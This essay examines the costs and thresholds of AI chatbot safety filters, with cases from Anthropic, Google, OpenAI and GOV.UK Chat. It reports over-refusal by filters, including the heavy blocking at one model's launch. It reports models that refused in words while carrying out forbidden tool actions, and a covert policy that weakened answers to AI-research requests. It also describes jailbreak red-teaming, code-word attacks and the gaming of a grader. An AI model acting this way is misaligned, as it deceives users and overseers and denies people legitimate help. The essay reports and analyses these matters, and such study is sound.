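A turn is one message and whatever the system returns. To get a rate per million turns, multiply 0.0252 percent by a million:

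0.000252 × 1,000,000 = 252 fewer wrong blocks per million turns

0.000013 × 1,000,000 = 13 more harmful answers per million shown

The two rates have slightly different denominators, but the filters blocked so few turns that this makes almost no difference. Dropping the message filter would therefore spare about 19 people a wrong block for each extra harmful answer it let through. That could be a good tradeoff if the harmful answer is a crude insult, but a terrible one if it helps somebody make a weapon.

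The second figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from only two additional answers. An automatic grader labeled the answers for harm because privacy and legal rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. Nobody checked the grader's accuracy on this traffic. If it misjudged two answers, the apparent increase could disappear or double. The replay also had no relevance labels, so it can't show how much more useful the chatbot would have become.

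### Rewriting a flagged answer

A system can rewrite a flagged answer instead of blocking it. In this arrangement, a second model writes a safer version, and the same filter checks it. If the filter flags that version too, the user gets the policy notice, and the system does not try again.

Hu and colleagues tested several designs. In the one they chose, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, processes the request. Two small classifiers use the numbers it computes internally to determine whether the request calls for a rewritten answer or a refusal, and what subject it concerns. Qwen3-4B then writes the new answer, following instructions for that kind of request.

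This rescued 117 of the 120 blocked conversations, and human reviewers judged all 117 new answers safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68 to 95.04 percent, slightly above the figure with no filter, because some answers that had been harmful became useful. Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40 percent because the filter had missed 30 harmful answers, so the rewriting model never received them.

Rewriting resembles OpenAI's safe-completion training but happens outside the chatbot's model, so a company can add it to a model it cannot retrain. However, users wait longer when an answer is flagged. The chosen design took about half a second on average to rewrite an answer, compared with nearly 14 seconds when a language model made both preliminary decisions. These times exclude generating the original answer and running the filter's own checks.

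The word "rewriting" is also slightly misleading, because 72 of the 109 new answers the researchers examined were refusals. These averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the originals. The other 37 kept more of the content. A few answers on subjects close to self-harm lost the crisis-line information that the originals contained. They would still have counted as safe and relevant, although a person in danger might have needed that information most.

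The public version of the system shows how this could happen. An automatic process improved the rewriting instructions by scoring the answers they produced. Passing the filter made up 60 percent of the score, relevance 30 percent and a separate harmlessness rating 10 percent, so nothing specifically rewarded keeping a telephone number.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the filter needs the whole answer, the company must either hold the answer back until the filter has finished or show text that the filter has not yet approved. At 50 tokens a second, holding back a 500-token answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen for ten seconds.

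A streaming filter checks the answer as it is generated, but it has to classify the opening without the text that follows. A good reply to the paracetamol question might begin by saying that an overdose can damage the liver, then advise calling a doctor. A filter that checks every token could stop that reply at "overdose", before the user gets the advice.

Wang and colleagues compared two closely related small filters. The one that read the finished answer had an over-refusal rate of 17.09 percent, and the streaming version had a rate of 28.37 percent. A much larger streaming filter from the same family had a rate of 11.41 percent, so size can make up for some of the missing context. Kavumba and colleagues compared two related filters with 8 billion weights and found an average F1 of 83.6 out of 100 for the one that read whole answers and 80.4 for the streaming one.

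Repeated checks also create more chances for mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent. Over a harmless 20-sentence answer, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, but false alarms are a serious enough problem that Kavumba and colleagues count an answer as harmful only after two alarms in a row.

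Training a streaming filter is also difficult because developers must decide how to label an unfinished answer. If a harmful answer begins with "The", labelling every part of it as harmful would teach the filter to treat "The" as a sign of harm. Some developers instead mark the exact point where an answer becomes harmful, but finding that point is expensive and often a matter of opinion.

Kavumba and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating where an answer is heading. They give the unfinished answer to four language models, and each writes four possible continuations. Another filter scores each of the 16 results from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The average becomes the label:

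v = (1/16) Σ<sub>m</sub> s<sub>m</sub>

Here s<sub>m</sub> is the score of continuation m. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the label is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low label because most of its continuations are harmless. The new filter may inherit mistakes from the filter that does the scoring.

Of 813 harmful answers, their largest filter flagged 92.6 percent in time and 2.5 percent late, and missed 4.9 percent. An existing streaming filter of the same size flagged 89.9 percent in time and 2.2 percent late, and missed 7.9 percent. "In time" means before the end of the sentence in which the harm first appears, so a user may already have read most of that sentence. The harm began in the first sentence of 91 percent of the answers, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later.

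A short delay can solve part of the problem. Yu and colleagues' filter checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five test sets, the filter caught 90.5 percent of harmful answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of harmless answers at some point, though the rate on one set was 15.2 percent. Interrupting one harmless answer in 14 would be intolerable for a company with millions of users, but these test sets contain far more sensitive material than ordinary conversation.

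Wang and colleagues keep the token-by-token check, but when it flags an answer, another version of the filter predicts how the answer will probably continue and reassesses it. The system blocks the answer only if both versions classify it as unsafe. This reduced over-refusal from 28.37 to 7.20 percent.

Li and Zhan use the chatbot's internal numbers to predict whether its answer will be harmful. They report that this method detects harm about as well as message filters do, with much less over-refusal. It requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a chatbot from another company usually could not use it.

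### When the chatbot can act

Many chatbots can now use tools, which are programs that let a model search a database, send an email or make a payment. A company can withhold a harmful answer after the model has written it, but it may be unable to take back a payment. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, point out that a forbidden tool call can do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. A filter that reads only the final answer would act too late to prevent that damage.

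The final answer can also be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 simulated tools for work in areas such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them to misuse the tools. All six sometimes refused in words but carried out the forbidden action anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data-protection rules while requesting the protected clinical data. The researchers found 219 such cases even after instructing the models to check that each action was authorised. An answer filter would let these replies through because they read as polite refusals.

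Refusing a request in chat doesn't guarantee refusing to act on it, either. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on matching versions of the same requests, some written for ordinary chat and some for a chatbot with tools. Between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool versions also named particular tools, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

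The model with the lowest rate used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so it was not especially careful. Instructions that stressed safety helped some models much more than others, reducing the rate from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B.

More refusal training may not close this gap reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. In three cases, the training also made the models less likely to call a tool for harmful requests, but two other models stopped using the tool for harmless requests as well.

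There is a deeper reason why text filters suit actions poorly. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm in a threatening message is in its words, while the harm in an action often depends on who has permission to do what. "Cancel prescription 4417" is an innocent sentence. It is helpful if the patient asked for it and dangerous if the instruction came from a stranger's email that the chatbot happened to read. They express the condition for a permitted action as:

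auth(a) ⊆ A

Here auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, and A is the authority the user has granted. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. A filter given only the words of the command has no information about A. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a text filter's verdict on a command to erase a computer's files depends on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the command is irreversible.

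Li and Zhao conclude that developers should give a chatbot only the permissions its task needs and have separate software check each action against them. They also argue that no amount of training on text can make actions safe. That seems too strong as a general rule because some actions are harmful because of their content, and a filter that recognises death threats can also catch one in an outgoing email. But their argument fits the prescription example well, and a simple permission check could prevent that mistake without interpreting any language.

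Several new systems place the check between the model's decision to use a tool and the action itself. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one that can approve a tool call, block it or return it to the model with a correction. If the model keeps proposing a forbidden call, the system alerts a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes choosing between carrying out the action, asking the user and refusing. Asking would be sensible for the prescription, as long as the chatbot doesn't also ask before every harmless search.

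These checks can also over-refuse. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its filter sometimes gave too much weight to the name of a sensitive tool or to suspicious surrounding text, and too little to whether the user had authorised the action. The filter also occasionally treated an inefficient plan as a safety violation. Checks can also miss harm that is spread across several steps. For example, looking up a patient's address, opening a delivery form and changing the destination of a parcel of morphine might each pass a separate check.

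## Paying for computing, experts and annotators

A filter has to read harmless messages as well as harmful ones, so it adds to the cost of every conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking everything with a second model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost. Engineers have found much cheaper ways to check messages, but they still need people to write the rules, label examples and attack the finished system.

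### Training data from written rules

Anthropic has published two generations of a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The filter's "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, separate from the document that guides Claude's general behaviour. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining the chemistry of baking and forbids helping someone purify a restricted chemical.

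The researchers gave the list to a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests on all the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals because these can make the filter less accurate. Programs then produced more versions of the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and disguising them with known attack methods. The researchers added harmless text from contractors and trained one filter for messages and another for answers.

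When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list of permitted and forbidden subjects and generate new examples instead of collecting and labelling them by hand. The permitted subjects need as much care as the forbidden ones, because Sharma and colleagues found them essential for limiting over-refusal.

### What the first system cost

The filters added an estimated 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's price list, and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the chatbot processed an average of about 19,300 input tokens and generated about 600. The filters have to process all of these tokens again but generate almost none, so about 97 percent of the tokens they handle are the chatbot's input. They cost much less to run than the chatbot because Sharma and colleagues built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller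 model.

The second figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and applies only to the chemical-weapons filter. A version with broader rules wrongly flagged about 1.74 percent of real traffic.

Outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused about 44 percent of traffic and would have been useless as a product. The improved filters had a low cost and did well in automated tests, but neither version went through that long human trial.

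### Probes and cascades

The second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the original filters had trouble with answers that used code words. An answer about "food flavourings" looks innocent unless the filter also reads the message that gave the phrase its hidden meaning. A single filter that read both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers more than halved the number of successful attacks, but needed 50 percent more computing than the original pair of filters.

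Anthropic reduced the cost with a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant and z is the score. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. Anthropic's probe averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

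Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the chatbot has to compute anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. This arrangement is called a cascade. A false alarm from the probe costs some computing and perhaps a short wait, but it doesn't block the user, so the probe can afford to be suspicious. The average cost is:

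cost per message = c<sub>1</sub> + p × c<sub>2</sub>

Here c<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first check, c<sub>2</sub> that of the second, and p the share of messages that reach the second. In a month of real traffic, Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5 percent of messages. If the larger filter costs 1 unit per message and the probe costs 0.00005, the average cost per message is 0.00005 + 0.055 × 1, or about 0.055 units, which is about one-eighteenth of the cost of running the larger filter on every message.

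If the first check were instead a separate small model that cost a third as much as the second check, the average cost would be 0.33 + 0.055, or about 0.39 units, mostly for the first check. The probe's advantage also depends on who is using the chatbot. If half the messages came from chemists and looked suspicious, the average cost with the probe would rise to about 0.5 units.

Anthropic compared four designs. The computing column includes only the filters and sets Anthropic's re-creation of the 2025 design at 100.

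| Design | Filter computing | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for message and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth of the computing of the single filter and 3.5 percent of that of the original pair. Anthropic puts its overhead on the whole chatbot at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That is reasonably consistent with the comparison to the original pair, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent overhead is about 0.8 percent.

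Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent figure came from a different test. Compared with the re-created 2025 design, the drop is only about a third. The 0.05 percent figure, or one query in 2,000, comes from a trial in which the system ran in the background without blocking anyone.

### Harder inputs and slower checks

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe allows messages with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that this made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. By the cascade formula, a cost that low would mean sending only about 2 percent of messages to the language model. The error bars were wide, but Google was confident enough to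 use probes in its public Gemini products.

Kramár and colleagues' probes had trouble with long documents. If a probe averages its scores over 20,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 40 tokens makes up only 0.2 percent of the average. They therefore designed new probes that use the highest-scoring parts of the text instead. Training the probes on long documents would have given similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to the filter.

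A filter that reasons about each case uses more computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that reads a written policy and works out how it applies. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing, or about 19 percent on top of everything else. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1 percent, since Anthropic's filter covers only a narrow set of weapons. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which small filters select what the reasoning model reads.

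The extra computing gives OpenAI more freedom to change its rules. A conventional filter needs new labels and more training for each new policy, but Safety Reasoner can apply one as soon as someone writes it. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules and a lot of computing, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

Users also have to wait for these checks. In some circumstances, OpenAI runs its reasoning filter alongside the conversation and intervenes later if it finds a problem, so a user may already have read some of the harmful text. Small filters are much faster. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) proposes a chip that would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300. Their company hasn't made the chip yet, so this is an estimate. But the estimate implies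 the B300 already needs less than a twentieth of a second, which most people would hardly notice in a chat.

### Experts who attack the system

Companies hire people for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave. For the first Constitutional Classifiers prototype, about 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including professors and experienced attackers. Roughly 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

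Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total. That averages about $20 an hour, which is low pay for skilled work. Nearly all the money depended on results, so many participants probably earned little for their time.

The second system took about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours, or about 43 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000. These figures exclude the staff who wrote the rules, ran the programme and checked the reports.

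Some of that checking needs specialist knowledge. Anthropic used a language model to grade the answers attackers obtained, comparing each one with a list of expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that the model had trouble distinguishing general science from instructions that would help someone. Some attackers scored well by asking for very long answers, which were likely to mention more of the expected details. A chemist might see that such an answer was useless, but a company can't ask a chemist to read every attempt.

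Red-teaming also finds faults unrelated to the filter's accuracy. In one attack on the first system that appeared to succeed completely, the filter had flagged the harmful answer, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

### Annotators and the material they read

Developers need a much larger group of people to label ordinary examples. OpenAI has observed that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. The work grows with each language the filter has to cover. If three people each labelled 5,000 examples in each of 20 languages, they would make 300,000 judgements, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each.

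Translation can reduce this work, and Anthropic used it to make its training data more varied. But a threat translated from English may not resemble the threats that Swahili speakers write, so a developer still needs Swahili speakers to test how well a filter handles the language.

People also have to read the harmful examples to label them. Much of the reporting on this work comes from Kenya, where outsourcing companies have long done it for foreign technology firms. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who wanted the companies to acknowledge the harm the work does to people. One of them, called Wabe in the article, had taught science to university students before he joined Sama, the contractor that then did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, and within a few weeks he was seeing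 his friends' faces in the shadows.

Workers formed the African Content Moderators Union the same year. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* links the union's creation to the problems workers faced at Sama in Nairobi.

More recent reports suggest that the problems continue. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) described AI models as built on the labour of underpaid African workers. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, March 2026) reported that Kenyans were still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots. The Data Labelers Association was organising them. According to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa), more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they describe as exploitative.

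Psychological harm is also still disputed. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in November that moderators in Nairobi said their work for Meta had damaged their mental health. This raises the question of who is accountable when a global company relies on workers elsewhere to keep its platform safe. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing.

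These accounts don't show how many annotators suffer lasting harm or what a typical worker earns. Some are about social media rather than chatbots, though both jobs can involve reading disturbing material and sorting it under a written policy. But similar complaints have continued for three years, which suggests that the industry has not corrected the problems reported in 2023.

Generated training data could spare people some of this reading, because a model writes the harmful examples. But a filter that does well on invented examples may do poorly on real text, as Chen and colleagues found with pretraining data. A developer therefore still has to check the filter against real messages, some of which will be upsetting to read.

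### GOV.UK Chat and its deadline

A small team can't afford most of this. GOV.UK Chat uses guidance from the government's website to answer questions about British government services. In 2024, red-teaming exposed problems with its answers that the team didn't think it could fix by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records the three methods the team considered that July for checking answers.

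| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call to a language model for each rule | Easier to see which rule caused a block, and to change one rule | Slower and more expensive, with more risk of exceeding the provider's usage limits |
| One call that checks every rule | Faster and cheaper | Harder to see the reason for a block, and a complicated prompt may fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accurate and suited to the service | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra running costs |

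Checking all the rules in one call is cheaper because the model processes the answer only once. Suppose there are ten rules of 200 tokens each and the answer is 400 tokens long. Ten separate calls would use 10 × (200 + 400), or 6,000 input tokens, while a combined call would use 10 × 200 + 400, or 2,400.

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had performed well in tests, and a single error message for users whose answer failed the check. According to the record, it did so to meet the deadline for a live pilot. It accepted that it would not fine-tune a model for comparison and would have to find out later how often the guardrail blocked good answers. It also considered missed harms acceptable because the pilot was closed to the general public. That was a reasonable risk for a chatbot that explains tax forms, but it would be much harder to justify for one that talks to people in crisis.

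The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, in the pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, which the team attributes mainly to slower and more powerful models. Showing answers as the model writes them would make the wait feel shorter, but the team would first have to redesign some of the guardrails, which it expects to take substantial work.

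The chatbot currently withholds each answer until it has passed a check, according to *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's public record of the system. The record also describes a much cheaper first step, in which a simple program rejects any question containing a pattern such as an email address or card number before the question reaches a language model.

In April 2026, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* still described the approach chosen for the pilot, in which a single call checks each answer against several rules. Another call checks the question. The answer check now reports which rules an answer has triggered, which restores some of the transparency the team gave up. The team has also switched suppliers from OpenAI to Anthropic.

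Even this modest arrangement needed outside help. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits content designers, legal advisers and red teams that included the UK's AI Security Institute. A government department can get help from that institute more easily than a small charity can. The chatbot opened to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

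### Costs that fall and costs that return

Computing costs have fallen quickly and could fall further. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that a B300 chip running a small language model used between 391 and 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic required, depending on how many people shared the chip. Better hardware could therefore make small filters much cheaper without changing how they work.

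Other costs return with each new chatbot model. A probe is trained on one model's activations, and a new model produces different ones, so the developer has to retrain the probe. Retraining is cheap compared with testing the probe. A separate filter that reads only text can stay in place, but its developer still has to check whether it catches the new model's mistakes. The GOV.UK team has a similar problem because its guardrails are instructions to a language model, and replacing that model can change how the guardrails behave even if the instructions stay the same.

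Automation may reduce some of the expert work. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to design new probes and help with red-teaming, and reported promising early results. Anthropic also uses models to generate attacks for training, but its researchers still recommend regular human red-teaming, because a filter developed using only generated tests can do well on those tests and badly elsewhere.

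Large companies can bear these recurring costs more easily. At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,700 hours of red-teaming would cost $170,000. That would be less than 0.02 cents per message if spread over a billion messages, but about $6.50 per question if spread over the 26,000 that people asked in GOV.UK Chat's pilots. A small operator therefore has good reason to rent a model whose developer has already paid for the testing, and to spend its own money on the risks specific to its service.

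## Setting how readily the guardrail blocks

Any filter will score some harmless messages higher than some harmful ones, so the company has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a message or sends it for a closer check. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better filter reduces this tradeoff.

### Weighing a wrong block against a miss

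Suppose a filter's score for a message is p, the probability that answering it would be harmful. If the system answers, the expected cost is p × C<sub>miss</sub>, where C<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of letting a harmful request through. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>block</sub>, where C<sub>block</sub> is the cost of turning away a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper option when:

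p × C<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>block</sub>

Adding p × C<sub>block</sub> to both sides and dividing by C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub> gives the rule:

p > C<sub>block</sub> / (C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price in pounds on either.

| How much worse a miss is than a wrong block | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
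|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times worse | 9.1% |
| 100 times worse | 1% |
| 10,000 times worse | 0.01% |

The top row might suit a crude joke, and the bottom row a request for help with a pathogen. In the bottom row, the system should block a message even when the odds are several thousand to one that a student or doctor wrote it. A block can therefore be correct under the rule even if it looks absurd to the sender. The table also shows why one threshold for every subject would work badly.

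### Probabilities and costs that nobody agrees on

The rule needs p to be calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 messages with a score of 1 percent are harmful. Many filters are not calibrated because their training data contains a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does.

A filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages might give a new message a score of 0.9, meaning that in the training mix the odds are 9 to 1 that such a message is harmful. If only one real message in 100,000 is harmful, the developer has to divide those odds by about 100,000, which gives a probability of about 0.009 percent. That is just under the 0.01 percent cutoff, so the system should answer the message even though the filter appeared to rate it as 90 percent likely to be harmful.

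Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of labelling. In a sample of 10,000 messages that each have a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful, one would be harmful on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To tell 0.01 percent from 0.001 percent with any confidence, people would have to read about 100,000 messages, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each. They would also have to agree on the labels, which the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues could not do for suicide and self-harm.

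The harm from each kind of error is even harder to settle. If one manager thinks a miss is 1,000 times worse than a wrong block and another thinks it is 100,000 times worse, their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The two errors also affect different people. A wrong block affects the user, while a miss may harm a stranger who has never used the chatbot. The company that chooses the threshold is affected by either error mostly through complaints, lost customers or government pressure. Hu and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on harmful answers, which avoids naming a ratio, but choosing the ceiling implicitly sets one.

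### When harmful messages are rare

Even an accurate filter will block mostly harmless messages if harmful ones are rare enough. For example, if 10 in a million messages are harmful, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless messages will block about 10 harmful messages and 500 harmless ones. That 0.05 percent is about the share of traffic that Anthropic's second-generation weapons filter refused.

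Harmful messages caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Harmless messages blocked: 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

Share of blocks that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

The filter blocks about 500 harmless messages to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones. A company that closed an account after a single block would shut out about 50 innocent people for every guilty one.

The filter may still be worth using despite this. The next table, which also uses invented figures, compares it with two other thresholds and with no filter. Each wrong block counts as 1 unit of loss.

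| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed, on average | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 10 | 500 | 100,000 |
| High | 50 | 4 | 250 | 40,050 |
| Medium | 500 | 0.5 | 525 | 5,500 |
| Low | 20,000 | 0.1 | 20,005 | 21,000 |

If a miss is 50 times worse than a wrong block, the high threshold is best and the medium one is slightly worse than having no filter. If a miss is 10,000 times worse, the medium threshold is easily the best, although 98 percent of its blocks are mistakes. Even then, the low threshold blocks too much. Moving from medium to low blocks another 19,500 harmless messages to catch an average of 0.4 more harmful ones, so each additional blocked message has about a 0.002 percent chance of being harmful, which is below the cutoff.

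Suppose a service has a billion users who each send three messages a day. At the same illustrative rates, the medium threshold would block 1.5 million harmless messages every day and still miss 1,500 harmful ones. Checking the blocks by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. If the wrong blocks were spread evenly, each user would get one less than once in 600 days, and hardly anyone would notice. But filters tend to repeat their mistakes on the same subjects. If all the wrong blocks fell on 1 percent of users, such as nurses, toxicology students and people who test computer security, each of them would be wrongly blocked about once a week.

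### Claude Fable 5's broad launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters set to block very readily. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, which is called a fallback, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would catch harmless requests and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

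The change was greatest in biology. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, they outperformed models built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

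Falling back to an older model instead of refusing changes both harms in the rule. A wrong block does less harm because someone with a harmless question still gets an answer. If it does a fifth as much harm as a refusal, a threshold of 0.01 percent falls to 0.002 percent, and the system can justify blocking much more. But someone with a harmful question also gets the older model, so the harm of a miss should include only the extra help that the newer model gives.

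Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters' "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any previous launch. A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests the filters miss. It also gives some protection against people who try to get round the filters, because someone who gets only slightly past them usually reaches a harmless answer.

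Users soon complained that Fable 5 blocked too much. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. The security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the filters. According to *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026), the excessive blocking became a running joke in biology. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

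The effect of a block depended on the product. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while a business using the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) could get a refusal. Switching models also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. Testers who wanted to measure Fable 5 had to search the logs for tasks that Opus 4.8 had completed.

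Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By that account, the miss had done almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A visible miss can therefore lead a company to block more even when it considers the miss minor.

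### The hidden restriction on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another restriction that users couldn't see. When the system detected a request related to developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the software used to train them, it was designed to weaken its answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

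Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help.

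By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets through, so making one robust takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

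A hidden mistake harms the user more than a visible one, though the original argument makes some sense if false positives are the only downside. An engineer who sees a fallback notice can use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it for a week. Hidden mistakes are also harder for the company to find, since people can't report a wrong block they never notice.

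After Anthropic made the restriction visible, critics still disputed whether it should exist. Most critics of the biology filter accept that helping someone make a biological weapon would be terrible, but Howard and Lambert disputed that helping outsiders with AI research was harmful at all. No threshold could satisfy both sides of that argument. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

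### The August biology rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter, which had taken several weeks to develop. Staff rewrote the filter's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research while blocking fewer ordinary questions.

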